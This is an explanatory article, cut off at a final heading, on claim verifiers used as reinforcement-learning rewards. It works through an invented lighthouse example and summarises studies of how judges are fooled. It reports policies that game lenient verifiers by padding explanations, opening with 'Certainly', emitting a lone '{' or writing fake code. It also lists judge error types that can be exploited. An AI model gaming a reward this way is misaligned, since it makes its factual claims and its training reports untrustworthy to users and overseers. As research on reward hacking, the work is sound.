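# Exploitable weaknesses of claim verifiers used as reinforcement-learning rewards

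## What is a claim verifier, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A claim verifier takes a factual statement, retrieves evidence about it and uses a language model to judge the statement against that evidence. Researchers first built these systems to measure how often language models state falsehoods in long answers. More recently, several groups have used them to train models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the verifier checks them, and training adjusts the model to make answers that pass more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number that training tries to increase is called the reward.

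Language models often mix true and false statements in one fluent answer, and human fact-checkers are too slow and expensive to check the thousands of answers that a training run produces. A verifier can check them all, but it makes mistakes. Some mistakes only add noise, but others reward the policy for false claims, which training then makes more common. When the reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the result is reward hacking. How easily the policy can exploit a verifier depends on how the verifier is built, which is easiest to see by following a single answer through it.

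### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Suppose a user asks a model about the lighthouse at Carrow Head, an invented place. The model answers: "Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871. Its tower is 32 metres high, and Thomas Ord was its first keeper." The date and the keeper are right, but the tower is only 23 metres high.

The verifier first has a language model split the answer into three claims, each a single checkable statement that makes sense alone. "Its tower is 32 metres high" becomes "The tower of Carrow Head lighthouse is 32 metres high." The verifier then turns each claim into a search query and retrieves web pages or passages. For the date, the search returns a heritage charity's page that confirms 1871. For the height, it returns the same page, which mentions a 23-metre tower, and a sailing guide that gives the lamp's height as 32 metres above the sea. For the keeper, it returns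 nothing useful, because the only record of Thomas Ord is a handwritten log in a county archive.

A second language model, the judge, then receives each claim with its evidence and makes an entailment judgment, deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A careful judge would mark the date as supported, the height as contradicted and the keeper as inconclusive.

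This procedure comes from three evaluation tools. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed breaking a long answer into "atomic facts" and counting the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. They tested this on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. They chose a unit smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each, so a real verifier has far more to check than the lighthouse example suggests.

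In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. Later that year, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that the earlier tools extracted everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number." Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could plausibly check. Like SAFE, it searches Google. It uses the claim itself as the query and gives the judge the title, link and short snippet of up to ten results, but not the full pages.

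Song and colleagues also had people label 320 claims against the evidence that this search returned. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. It was inconclusive for the remaining 42%, either because the claim was too general or because no result mentioned some part of it. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category, so VeriScore normally returns only two verdicts. A reward based on those verdicts treats contradicted and inconclusive claims the same unless its designer separates them again.

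### From verdicts to a number

A support-based reward gives credit for a claim only if the verifier finds evidence for it. Its simplest form is factual precision,

$$R_{\text{support}} = \frac{F}{T},$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims in the answer. The lighthouse answer has one supported claim out of three, and it scores 1/3. The inconclusive claim about the keeper costs exactly as much as the false claim about the height.

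Min and colleagues defined this quantity and stated its three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a given fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly satisfy all three. They also warned that the score ignores recall, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts. This is a known limitation when comparing finished models, but using the score as a reward encourages the model to exploit this weakness.

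A contradiction-based reward starts from the opposite default:

$$R_{\text{contradiction}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verifier finds a contradiction in the answer,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, introduced this form under the name Binary RAR, for binary retrieval-augmented reward. The lighthouse answer scores 0, because of the height alone. Remove or correct the height and it scores 1, with the keeper still unconfirmed. There is a small mismatch in the paper's own account. It calls an answer correct if evidence supports all the information in it, yet the formula asks only for the absence of contradictions, and answers with unconfirmed claims fall in between. (What a reward ought to do with such claims is a hard question in its own right.)

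It helps to put the original answer, A, beside three other answers that the same model might have written to the same question:

| Answer | Verdicts | Support-based, $F/T$ | Contradiction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened 1871, 32 metres, keeper Ord | supported, contradicted, inconclusive | 1/3 | 0 |
| B: opened 1871, 23 metres, keeper Ord | supported, supported, inconclusive | 2/3 | 1 |
| C: opened 1871 | supported | 1 | 1 |
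| D: opened 1817, 32 metres, keeper Ord | contradicted, contradicted, inconclusive | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas correctly score B above A. But factual precision also scores C above B, even though B has every fact right and C is the least informative of the truthful answers. The contradiction-based reward gives B and C the same score. It would also give 1 to an answer that makes no claims.

Developers have patched the basic forms in several ways. VeriScore, as an evaluation score, combines precision with a measure of recall, $\min(F/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in answers to that kind of prompt. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, built a training reward with three terms:

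$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer preferred to a reference answer}].$$

The middle term rewards detail at a diminishing rate. A second supported claim adds about 0.41 before weighting, and a twenty-first adds about 0.05. For the last term, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, and the term adds to the reward if the new answer is better. The team added the 1 in the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also helps in another way. Answers B and C both now score 1/2 on the first term, so the one-claim answer loses its advantage even without the detail term.

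*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward. Its factual term is 1 if reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for garbled text and thin answers. Answer B therefore gets nothing for its facts, because of the claim about the keeper, while C gets full marks. So calling a reward "binary" does not specify how it treats an unconfirmed claim. None of these counts measure whether a claim answers the question, either. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reward built from supported and total claims gives as much credit for a true but irrelevant claim as for a relevant one.

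### From a number to a changed model

Most of these projects update the policy with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the verifier scores them all, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $n$ is

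$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Under factual precision, the four lighthouse answers average 1/2, so A gets −0.17, B gets +0.17, C gets +0.50 and D gets −0.50. C, the shortest answer, has the largest positive advantage. Under the contradiction-based reward, the average is again 1/2, and B and C get +0.50 each. The Meta team used the formula unchanged, while the Binary RAR team also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both teams added a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues removed it.

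Two features of this arithmetic matter for exploitation. First, the advantage applies to the whole answer. Every word in answer B becomes more likely, including the unconfirmed keeper, and the correct date in answer A becomes less likely along with the false height. Second, only differences within the group count. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Likewise, a verifier that scored every answer too high by the same amount would do no damage. The damage comes when it overscores some answers more than others, and a group of varied attempts at one question is likely to reveal such differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods because the comparison with the group is the only training signal.

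### Accepting a bad claim, rejecting a good one

Suppose the judge marks the claim that the tower is 32 metres high as supported because "32 metres" appears in the sailing guide, even though the guide gives that figure as the height of the lamp above the sea. This error is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of bad claims that a verifier accepts. Answer A's reward rises from 1/3 to 2/3 under factual precision and from 0 to 1 under the contradiction-based reward. A now gets the same reward as B under either formula, so training no longer favours the true height over the false one. A lenient verifier often makes this kind of error.

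A false negative is a good claim that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of good claims it rejects. The claim that Thomas Ord was the first keeper is true, but a support-based reward counts it as a failure. The judge correctly reported that the evidence settled nothing. The error came from the search, which could not reach evidence that would settle the claim. A test that gives the judge fixed evidence and compares its verdicts with human ones would record no error. So an error rate means little unless one knows whether the testers compared the verdicts with the evidence or with the truth.

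Contradiction-based rewards don't penalize missing evidence, but they can still produce false negatives. Suppose the search finds a page that names William Hay as keeper in 1874, and the judge takes this as contradicting the claim about Ord. Answer B's reward then falls from 1 to 0, although everything in the answer is true. With all-or-nothing rewards, such errors are a particular problem for long answers. If a verifier checks claims one by one and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones, with independent errors, a biography of 35 true claims has only about a 50% chance of full reward.

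### Why the checking is approximate, and why it is cheap

Reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks where a program can check the result. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In coding, it runs the submitted code against tests. The check is fast, and the same answer always gets the same mark. No such program exists for the lighthouse answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that there is no consistent and precise way to verify a long open-ended answer, and that asking a language model to judge it without evidence doesn't help, since that model hallucinates too. Retrieval helps by giving the judge evidence, but it also makes the verdict depend on the search results, so "supported" means only that the pages retrieved for that check support the claim.

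Human checking would be better, but Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography. At that price, a training step with 100 prompts and eight answers to each would cost $3,200. Automated checking is also expensive. At 35 claims per answer, the same step would require about 28,000 searches and judgments. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire took its reward from small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activations. It spent roughly $2,500 on about 360 training steps, or about $7 per step. Goodfire estimates that the same budget would have paid for three to five steps, at $500 or more each, with the most thorough option, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge.

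Developers therefore speed up verifiers by cutting back on the parts that determine their accuracy. The Meta team kept live Google searches but ran them in parallel, and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, both to extract claims and to judge them. This cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. The Binary RAR team went further by collecting and storing up to ten web pages for each prompt before training began. During training, a simple keyword-based retriever picked the eight most relevant passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The smaller Qwen3-32B then checked the whole answer against them in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This verifier handled two to four times as many answers in the same time as one that scored claims separately.

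Each of these savings can make the verifier less accurate, as the lighthouse example shows. Binary RAR finds its stored pages by searching with a reference answer from the dataset, before the policy has written anything. If that answer covered only the lighthouse's history, the stored pages might never mention its height, and nothing would contradict "32 metres". The Binary RAR team acknowledged that the store might not capture all possible information, but expected it to expose most errors. Short passages can leave out the words that qualify a figure. A smaller judge is presumably more likely to confuse the height of a tower with the height of a lamp, though how much size matters would need to be measured. Some developers have dropped the search altogether. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes compact reward models that assess a claim from knowledge the model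 already holds.

### Who trains on these verdicts, and who only measures with them

The clearest accounts of training come from research papers. These include papers on the Meta and Binary RAR projects and one by Wang and colleagues from Peking University and Xiaomi. Wang's team used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to judge the policy's claims against stored search results that the policy could not see. By May 2026, the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR were established enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used them as its two reinforcement-learning baselines.

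A careful project also needs a held-out verifier, one not used in training, to test whether the gains are real. Wang and colleagues tested on open-ended questions using Gemini 2.5 Pro with live search, so both the judge and the evidence differed from those used in training. The Meta team trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original. They called this partial evidence against overfitting to one judge. It is only partial because both versions follow the same procedure and use the same search engine.

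The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a related method used to train a large commercial model. Moonshot trained a judge to detect sentences that make a factual claim without supporting evidence in the context, and used it as a reward model. The context is the material the policy already has, such as the output of its tools. The judge does not search the web, so it can detect claims that a document doesn't support but not errors in the document itself.

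OpenAI describes using web-connected checkers for evaluation. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. On public benchmark prompts, OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, and further instances of o3 used a browsing tool to check them in batches of ten, marking each claim as true, false or unsure. Human reviewers agreed with the web-connected grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did, which supports the grader but casts doubt on human labels as a standard for judging it. OpenAI states in the same card that it used a score for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, as a reward in training, but it does not say that it used the factuality grader this way.

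The later cards follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models released that August, used a grader with web access to measure errors on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which covered medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports errors on conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate, and its section on hallucinations does not describe the grader. These cards do not establish that OpenAI trains on signals of this kind, though it may well do so. Public evidence about how policies behave when a claim verifier supplies the reward therefore comes mostly from the research projects. The policies in the Binary RAR and Xiaomi experiments had between four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the judges that marked their answers.

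## Why can a verifier that scores well in tests fail as a reward?

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that match human labels on a fixed set of claims. That accuracy depends on the mix of claims as well as on the verifier. Training changes the mix, because the policy writes the claims and the reward changes which ones it writes.

Suppose that 95% of the claims in a test are of ordinary kinds, which the verifier judges with 90% accuracy. The other 5% are false claims of one particular kind. Each takes a figure from the retrieved page and attaches it to the wrong thing, like the claim that gave the Carrow Head tower the height of its lamp. The verifier accepts 60% of these claims, so it judges only 40% of them correctly. Its accuracy over the whole test is

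$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.875.$$

Many developers would settle for 87.5%. Now suppose that training goes on until half of the policy's claims are of the misattached kind. The accuracy on what the policy actually writes is then

$$0.50 \times 0.90 + 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.65.$$

The verifier itself is the same as before, and on the original test it would still score 87.5%.

Whether training pushes the policy toward misattached figures depends on what else the policy could write. On an obscure subject, perhaps only 30% of its ordinary claims are true. If the verifier's 90% accuracy applies equally to true and false ordinary claims, it accepts 34% of them (27% that are true and 7% that are false). A misattached figure passes 60% of the time, so it earns more reward on average. On a familiar subject, where 90% of ordinary claims are true, 82% pass, so a misattached figure earns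 less. Neither result can be predicted from the verifier's overall accuracy.

Reward models fitted to human preferences have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls, to this kind of shift. Developers fit the reward model to answers from one version of the policy. If the model cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, the best fit for those answers is generally not the best fit for a later version's answers, and collecting more of the old answers doesn't help.

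*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge with better test scores made a worse reward in training on mathematics. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the known one, and a small language-model judge then reconsidered the answers that the program had rejected. Fine-tuning one such judge on labelled verdicts raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a test made up of rejected answers, and made its acceptances slightly more reliable. During training, however, the policy found patterns that the tuned judge mistook for correct answers, and its reward diverged from its correctness as measured by GPT-4o. At its best, this policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the untuned judge and 55.0% for one trained with the program alone. The test had consisted of genuine attempts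 at the problems, but judges of this type also often accepted empty symbols and garbled text.

A verifier can also get worse without any exploitation. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based programs reject more correct answers as the model writing them gets stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi suspected that fixed tests understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors, but noted in October 2026 that no study had measured this directly during training. Two papers from November 2026 come closer to doing so.

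### Training against a flawed copy of a known reward

When a judge provides the only score, nobody can tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. In this task, access-control rules determine whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains personal data. The policy being trained receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

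There are 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work through all of them and list every smallest set of features that is enough to settle a given decision. The exact reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these sets. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set. Recall, $R$, is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation covers. The reward is

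$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55.

The team then built seven flawed versions of this reward, each with one realistic defect. Before any training, they audited each version on pairs of specially written explanations whose true scores they knew. The audit measured selection error, the probability that the flawed version prefers the worse explanation of a pair, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 0 and a coin flip gives 0.5. This measure suits GRPO better than average accuracy does, because GRPO learns only from comparisons within a group. The audit also recorded whether each version scored explanations too high on average (optimistic, like a lenient claim verifier)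 or too low (pessimistic).

All the training runs below started from the same policy, with a true score of 0.731, and lasted 150 steps. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Its defect | Selection error | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
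| Recall-only | leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | checks only the word for "allow" or "block" | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | the same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | the same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
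| Stale rules | works from a rule set with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | a language model decides which features the text cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency reward produced the clearest reward hacking. By the end of the first run, it gave explanations an average of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The team measured both on 96 explanations for rule sets that the policy had not trained on. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, because citing nearly everything always settles the decision and this reward has no penalty for irrelevance. During training, citations per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also got shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding. The recall-only reward uses a different formula but also lacks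 a penalty for irrelevant features, and it led to the same padding.

The other defects had different effects. Under the outcome-only reward, almost every explanation contained the right word, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random noise gave the policy nothing to exploit, but it weakened the signal. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, and the policy ended up worse than it started. The stale rules scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, so they caused little or no harm.

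The language-model judge was also harmless, which the team had not expected. At the start of training, the judge (Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model) gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations whose true score was 0.731, so it looked exploitable. The audit had suggested otherwise, finding a low selection error and scores that were slightly low on average. The policy finished at 0.865, level with the 0.871 average of the two exact-reward runs. This was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features a few sentences mentioned, which is easier than deciding whether a web page supports a claim.

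Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple relation to these results:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u.$$

Here damage is the true score lost compared with exact-reward training, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which rewards within the group differed. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so for the same selection error, an optimistic reward did about 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic error rewards a bad behaviour, which the policy can then produce more often, while a pessimistic error mostly leaves good answers unrewarded. The factor $u$ explains why the outcome-only reward did less damage than the sufficiency reward, even though it ranked explanations worst of all.

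The team fitted those numbers after the runs, and they did not replicate. With a rewritten trainer, two model families and various technical settings, the sufficiency reward again lowered the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations for the gap, including the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and longer training, and none accounted for it. A more capable starting policy turned one negligible loss into a clear one, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit the flaw. Both values of $\beta$ shrank to less than a third of their original size. Optimistic rewards were still more damaging, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5).

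Another experiment used 14 real public rule sets, but the task was so easy that most training steps carried no signal, and the team could not distinguish any of the losses from zero. They trained no model with more than about four billion parameters. The experiments therefore support ranking defects by danger, but not predicting how much harm a particular defect will do.

### Which weakness the policy finds first

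A judge may have dozens of flaws, but a policy can only learn from the ones it happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their runs. The propensity $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is thus the number of times per step the judge would reward the pattern at the start of training.

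The experiment used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge received the policy's answer and the correct one and checked whether they matched. The patterns were 14 kinds of non-answer that had fooled such judges in earlier work, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare assertion that the answer is correct. A separate rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong, and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

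Before any patterns were planted, only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the policy showed any of them. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per training step. The team therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by answers showing the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three starting policies. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's false positive rate for it. Three control runs against the most vulnerable judge used the same examples with nothing planted, and none showed exploitation within 300 steps.

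Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Using the false positive rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of these runs, and using propensity alone in 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

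In six further runs, exposure recorded before training correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first. Each run started from a policy with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, a boast about "advanced algorithms" appeared in 2.13% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. A fake explanation of why the answer was correct appeared in 0.59%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Exposure was 3.3 for the boast and about 1.4 for the fake explanation. The boast took hold first, at step 60, although the judge was much more likely to accept the fake explanation.

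Exposure also helps to explain the result of Huang and colleagues, whose two judges Lyu's team reused. The tuned judge was more accurate on genuine answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the untuned judge. Policies exploited the tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the untuned one in a single run. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, a judge's accuracy was worse than chance at predicting where exploitation would happen. The false positive rate for each pattern was already a good predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. Exposure added most in predicting which pattern came first. It was less useful for predicting what happened later. In six runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more readily also took hold after the first, and sometimes replaced it.

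Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, it never occurred, even with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both cases. The difference came from the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Lyu's team used the version that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, each accepted answer receives

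$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of answers to easy problems, where the advantage is only 0.7 to 0.8. A trick that fools the judge therefore changes the policy much more on hard problems, because most other answers are rejected.

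Training also makes a pattern more common, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A trick that passes 60% of the time is accepted more often than the typical answer to a hard problem but less often than the typical answer to an easy one, as happened with the misattached figures on obscure and familiar subjects, respectively. However, the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

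These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a known list of tricks. Planting the tricks varied the policy's tendency to use them independently of the judge, which makes the causal argument strong. But it also means the study cannot show how often such patterns would arise without planting.

### The case for tolerating noise

Other researchers have found that training can survive many verifier errors. The theory comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. A correct answer earns a reward with probability $1-\text{FNR}$, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns one with probability FPR. The difference between the two is

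$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}.$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, so this difference drives learning. A verifier that makes each type of error 20% of the time has a $J$ of 0.6. In the mathematical model, any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, but more slowly, while a negative $J$ leads to collapse. In Python programming experiments with artificial noise, learning changed direction at $J = 0$, as predicted. The model assumes that the policy produces at least some correct answers to each prompt. It also describes the direction of learning only at one moment, and Rad and colleagues note that both error rates may drift as the policy changes.

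Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much reward error training can tolerate on simple programming tasks. In their main experiment, they reversed every reward in a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it was two points lower. The estimates are imprecise, since at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

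The effect depends on the type of noise. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. When 20% of groups are reversed, the correctly scored groups still outweigh them, and the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Reversing single answers scrambles the comparison inside the group and lowered scores more. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues also drew fresh errors each time a prompt came round, and they say that their artificial noise does not model persistent blind spots. Their two runs with actual language-model judges were less reassuring. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it then declined while the judge's reward kept rising.

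In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute some of the earlier evidence that models tolerate noisy data, because they found correct answers in training data that was supposedly all wrong. Models trained with truly wrong answer keys scored 8% to 10% lower on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Wrong answer keys also differ from freshly drawn noise because they produce the same wrong verdict every time.

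In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested random and systematic verifier errors separately. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added errors on purpose. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while that of a systematic error also depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a particular word. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed final performance. Systematic false negatives mostly had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

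Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word. It soon received full reward for right and wrong answers alike, and it stopped improving. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the policy began to write imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell below 1%, compared with about 85% under a clean verifier. "Python" did more harm because the imitation code was usually wrong, while the arithmetic in answers containing "Certainly" was mostly sound.

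The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth on either side. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but it produced a worse policy because its errors consistently pushed the answers in one direction. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in this experiment, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Training seems to amplify an error only if the policy can trigger it and it is rewarded fairly reliably.

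Some systematic errors still do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on a standard set of programming tests, which let some wrong programs through, with training on a much larger set. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of policies differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. An audit found that nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, yet their share did not grow over 400 steps. These were ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made. Each fitted a gap in the tests for one task, so they offered no general habit to learn, unlike a trick such as "Certainly", which works on every question. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

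*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that stayed reliable during training. The team had calibrated the judge's probabilities to match how often answers were right. They checked 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key over 100 steps. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never gained from overscoring.

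### What this means for claims checked by search

In all of these experiments, a program or an answer key could determine what was true, and none involved searching for evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues used access-control rules, Huang's and Lyu's teams used mathematics answers, and the studies of noise used mainly code and arithmetic.

GRPO's arithmetic is the same for every subject, so a claim verifier that ranks answers wrongly will reinforce the wrong answers. An answer it scores too leniently will be reinforced most strongly on questions where honest attempts usually fail, which for claims are probably questions about obscure people, places and events. The formula for hard problems applies directly to Binary RAR's all-or-nothing reward. By Lyu and colleagues' calculation, an accepted exploit would still count about twice as much on hard problems without the division by the standard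 deviation, which the Meta project omits.

The errors of a claim verifier are also mostly systematic. A judge given the same claim and the same stored pages will usually return the same verdict. Live search adds some variation, but a misleading page that ranks highly today will probably rank highly tomorrow. Evidence that models tolerate freshly drawn random errors is therefore only limited reassurance here.

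The largest difference may be in propensity. Lyu's team had to plant their patterns because the policy hardly ever produced them, whereas language models state plausible but false dates and heights without being taught to. If the judge accepts such claims, exposure could be high from the first training step. But common mistakes do not always spread, as Zhang's result shows. A stored page that misleads the judge about one lighthouse resembles a gap in the tests for one program. A habit that works across subjects would be closer to "Certainly", for example always attaching a figure that is likely to appear somewhere on the page.

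These specific tricks and thresholds do not carry over to claim verifiers. A lone "{" contains no claims, so a reward for supported claims gives it nothing, though a reward that only checks for contradictions would still pass it. The threshold of 1.92 rewarded exploits per step applies to rewards for whole answers, whereas wrongly accepting one claim in a 35-claim biography raises factual precision by less than 0.03. To estimate a claim verifier's exposure to exploitation, developers would have to measure how often the policy makes each kind of false claim and how often the judge accepts that kind.

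## When does a verifier accept a claim that its evidence does not support?

A judge can wrongly accept a claim for several reasons, and each gives a policy something different to exploit. The table shows six, using invented claims and passages about Carrow Head. Every passage is accurate, so the fault lies with the judge. (Search can also return pages that are wrong, which is a separate problem.)

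| Error | Claim | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic but no support | The keepers rescued 14 sailors in 1880. | The keepers recorded every wreck off the headland. |
| Only part of the claim supported | The lighthouse opened in 1871 and was the first on the coast with electric light. | The lighthouse opened in 1871. |
| Changed number or date | The last keeper left in 1986. | The last keeper left in 1968. |
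| Dropped qualifier | Visitors can climb the tower. | Visitors can climb the tower on the first Sunday in August. |
| Correlation read as cause | The lighthouse reduced the number of shipwrecks. | Fewer ships sank in the ten years after the lighthouse opened. |
| Gap filled from memory | The lamp had a Fresnel lens. | Sailors could see the lamp from 18 miles away. |

In the last row, the judge may supply the missing fact from its own knowledge that many lighthouses of the period had Fresnel lenses, whose ridges focus the light into a beam. Some of the other errors are easy to confuse with one another. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, has its judge decide whether a failing claim overstates a point in the source, like the claim about visitors, or adds a new point, like the claim about electric light.

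### Familiar topics, altered numbers and remembered facts

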